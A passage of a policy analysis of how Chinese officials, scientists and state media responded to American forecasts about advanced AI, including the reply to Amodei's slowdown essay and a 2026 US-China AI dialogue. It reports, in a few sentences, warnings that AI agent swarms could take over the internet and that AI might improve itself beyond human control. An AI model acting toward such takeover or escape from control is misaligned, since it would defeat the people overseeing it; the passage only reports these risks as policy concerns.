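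Other senior scientists differ on how far away AGI is and what to do about it. Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research at Tsinghua, believes that today's data-driven systems lack robustness and need to be combined with explicit knowledge. He said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has made forecasts since 2015, when he wrote about a "superbrain" that could surpass people and improve itself. According to Logogram, he has consistently predicted AGI for around 2045. His 2015 article appeared nine years before "Situational Awareness", so Chinese readers already had a domestic timeline, though a much longer one.

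Huang also signed the American-organised open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In mid-2025 he said the letter was the reason GPT-5 had still not come out. Logogram considers this implausible, since OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime. It suggests that Huang overestimated the letter's influence on Western laboratories.

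CSET's January 2025 study of Chinese critiques of large language models found that many leading Chinese scientists doubt these models are a sufficient route to AGI. According to CSET, China invests in language models but also funds other approaches, including brain-inspired research, while the big Western companies have invested mostly in language models. If so, the vague wording of the Five-Year Plan may reflect disagreement among advisers about which path to take. An official who believed the American essays would have to commit to language models and a date for AGI, and few of the scientists whom ministries consult would support both choices.

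### ChatGPT, chip controls, a commission and DeepSeek

Four events could each explain why Chinese leaders paid more attention to advanced AI after 2022. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks later. In November 2024 a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released R1.

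ChatGPT's release and the chip controls came so close together that timing alone can't show which prompted China's policies, but the content of the policies helps. Singer and Sheehan treat ChatGPT as the shock that convinced Chinese leaders their companies had fallen behind, after a period when many in the Party believed China had caught up or even moved ahead. The Politburo's sentence on general AI and the rules for generative AI both concern the kind of technology ChatGPT demonstrated. The rules also encourage Chinese innovation in chips, but they mainly cover services like ChatGPT, so ChatGPT is the best explanation for both texts.

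The chip controls better explain the state's growing concern with self-sufficiency. Triolo points out that officials drafted the previous Five-Year Plan before the controls, and that its successor puts far more weight on breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technology. In late 2022 the controls looked like a threat to the survival of Chinese AI development, and Beijing reacted before it could know that their initial effect would be modest. The effect was modest because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules.

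Economic weakness, unrelated to American AI, pushed policy in the same direction. China's growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens its control of technology companies when it feels behind or poor, and tightens it when it feels strong. They base this on only four periods since 2017, so it is more a useful summary than a tested rule. Still, it helps explain why a product like ChatGPT could influence policy more than a forecast. Chinese leaders could see for themselves how far behind their companies were, without relying on an essay's claims.

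The commission's proposal had the least visible effect on Chinese policy. Beijing announced the "AI Plus" campaign in March 2024, eight months before the proposal, and the Party's yearly economic conference took it up again a month after the proposal. The campaign aims to spread existing AI through hospitals, factories and government offices, which would be an odd response to a call for a Manhattan Project. Sixteen months after the proposal, the Five-Year Plan called only for researchers to explore paths to AGI.

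DeepSeek's success changed the mood more than the direction of policy. Leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings, and state companies and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's models. The Carnegie Endowment described the "AI Plus" opinions that followed as Beijing's latest strategy for winning the AI race, though the goal was to spread AI through the economy. Security also tightened: Zhejiang province reportedly screened investors who wanted to meet DeepSeek's managers, some employees gave up their passports, and the authorities told leading researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Aschenbrenner had urged American laboratories to protect their secrets in similar ways, but DeepSeek's success gave Chinese officials a simpler reason to do so than his essay.

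### The reply to Amodei's slowdown essay

Beijing responded directly to one American essay, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026. In it, Amodei called for slowing the development of the most advanced models and warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. He wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but he also wanted the United States to keep its lead. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China and crack down on smuggling.

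The next day, the Global Times, a nationalistic state newspaper, called the essay a Cold War script. Asked about it on Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said, "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, argue that Beijing was mostly replying to what Amodei wrote about China. Over June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had all said that safety might require slower development. Chinese media covered these statements, but officials did not respond. They responded within two days to Amodei's essay, which attacked the Party. This difference supports Sheehan and Zhuang's argument, though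 the coming summit between Trump and Xi may also have made officials quicker to defend their position.

In January, Wallstreetcn cut Amodei's warning about the Party from its translation of "The Adolescence of Technology" and kept most of the rest. In September, state newspapers did the opposite, building their editorials around his passages on China and giving little space to the slowdown. Readers who relied on state media learned what Amodei wanted to do to China, but much less about why he thought AI was becoming dangerous.

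State media also used Western trend research in arguments against the United States. Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who said that American companies wanted others to slow down while they kept running. The newspaper cited Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, as evidence of American anxiety. Tang Jie of Zhipu, however, had warned in January that the gap might be widening. The newspaper chose the figure that made China look strongest, and nothing suggests that the figure had influenced any policy.

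Chinese reactions outside the state press were less hostile. Sheehan and Zhuang found much scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown could work, but they distinguish this from rejection. Some influential members of China's AI policy community told them they were increasingly worried about the most advanced models and interested in slowing development. Sheehan and Zhuang don't name these people, so readers can't check how close they are to decisions. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, notes that many Americans argue against slowing down because they assume China never would. Sheehan and Zhuang's conversations suggest that this assumption is too simple, though they are far from a Chinese commitment to slow down.

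*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) gives a reason for the scepticism that has little to do with Amodei. Chinese companies are also working on AI that improves itself, but they are short of compute and expect it to be a long time before progress escapes human control. Policymakers seem to agree, and worry more about deepfakes, social unrest and chatbots that contradict the official position on Taiwan. People who hold this view have little reason to accept a slowdown now, especially one that would leave China behind.

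Official concern about advanced AI was nevertheless growing. The day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that AI in the hands of hostile forces could threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure. He also accused "certain nations" of using their lead to hold others back, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Chen was probably not responding to Amodei, since a minister's article is unlikely to be ready in a day.

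That same week China published the third version of its AI safety governance framework. According to enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek summary of the Guardian's reporting, the new version covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks by stronger models and the still hypothetical case of an AI that improves itself. An analyst at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. Chinese regulators had thus taken up the main worry of the American essays as a hypothetical risk, without giving a date for it.

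### The "Super Intelligence Dialogue"

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September 2026. According to the White House account reproduced in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they created a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November. They also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about incidents, and to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

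Xinhua, China's state news agency, used a different name, calling it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. It added that the technology was still developing and that all sides could discuss the matter and seek consensus.

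Neither government was using "super intelligence" as forecasters do. Aschenbrenner and the other American essayists mean AI far more capable than people. Trump wants a new name for all AI, even a chatbot that looks up train times, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The dialogue's name is therefore not evidence of whether either leader expects machines to surpass people soon. Anyone who searches for the term in Chinese documents from after September 2026 will have to check which meaning the writer intended.

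The two countries agreed to hold talks about AI risks. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing expressed approval of the talks two days after they were announced. But the obstacles that Amodei's essay had exposed remained. In the ABC News report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety could look like while the United States restricts China's access to the chips that advanced AI needs.

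When the United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans brought technical specialists to discuss safety. The Chinese delegation came mainly from the foreign affairs side and had other priorities, and the talks stalled. If Beijing sends scientists such as Andrew Yao to the new talks, that will be a better sign that it takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously than any wording in a fact sheet.
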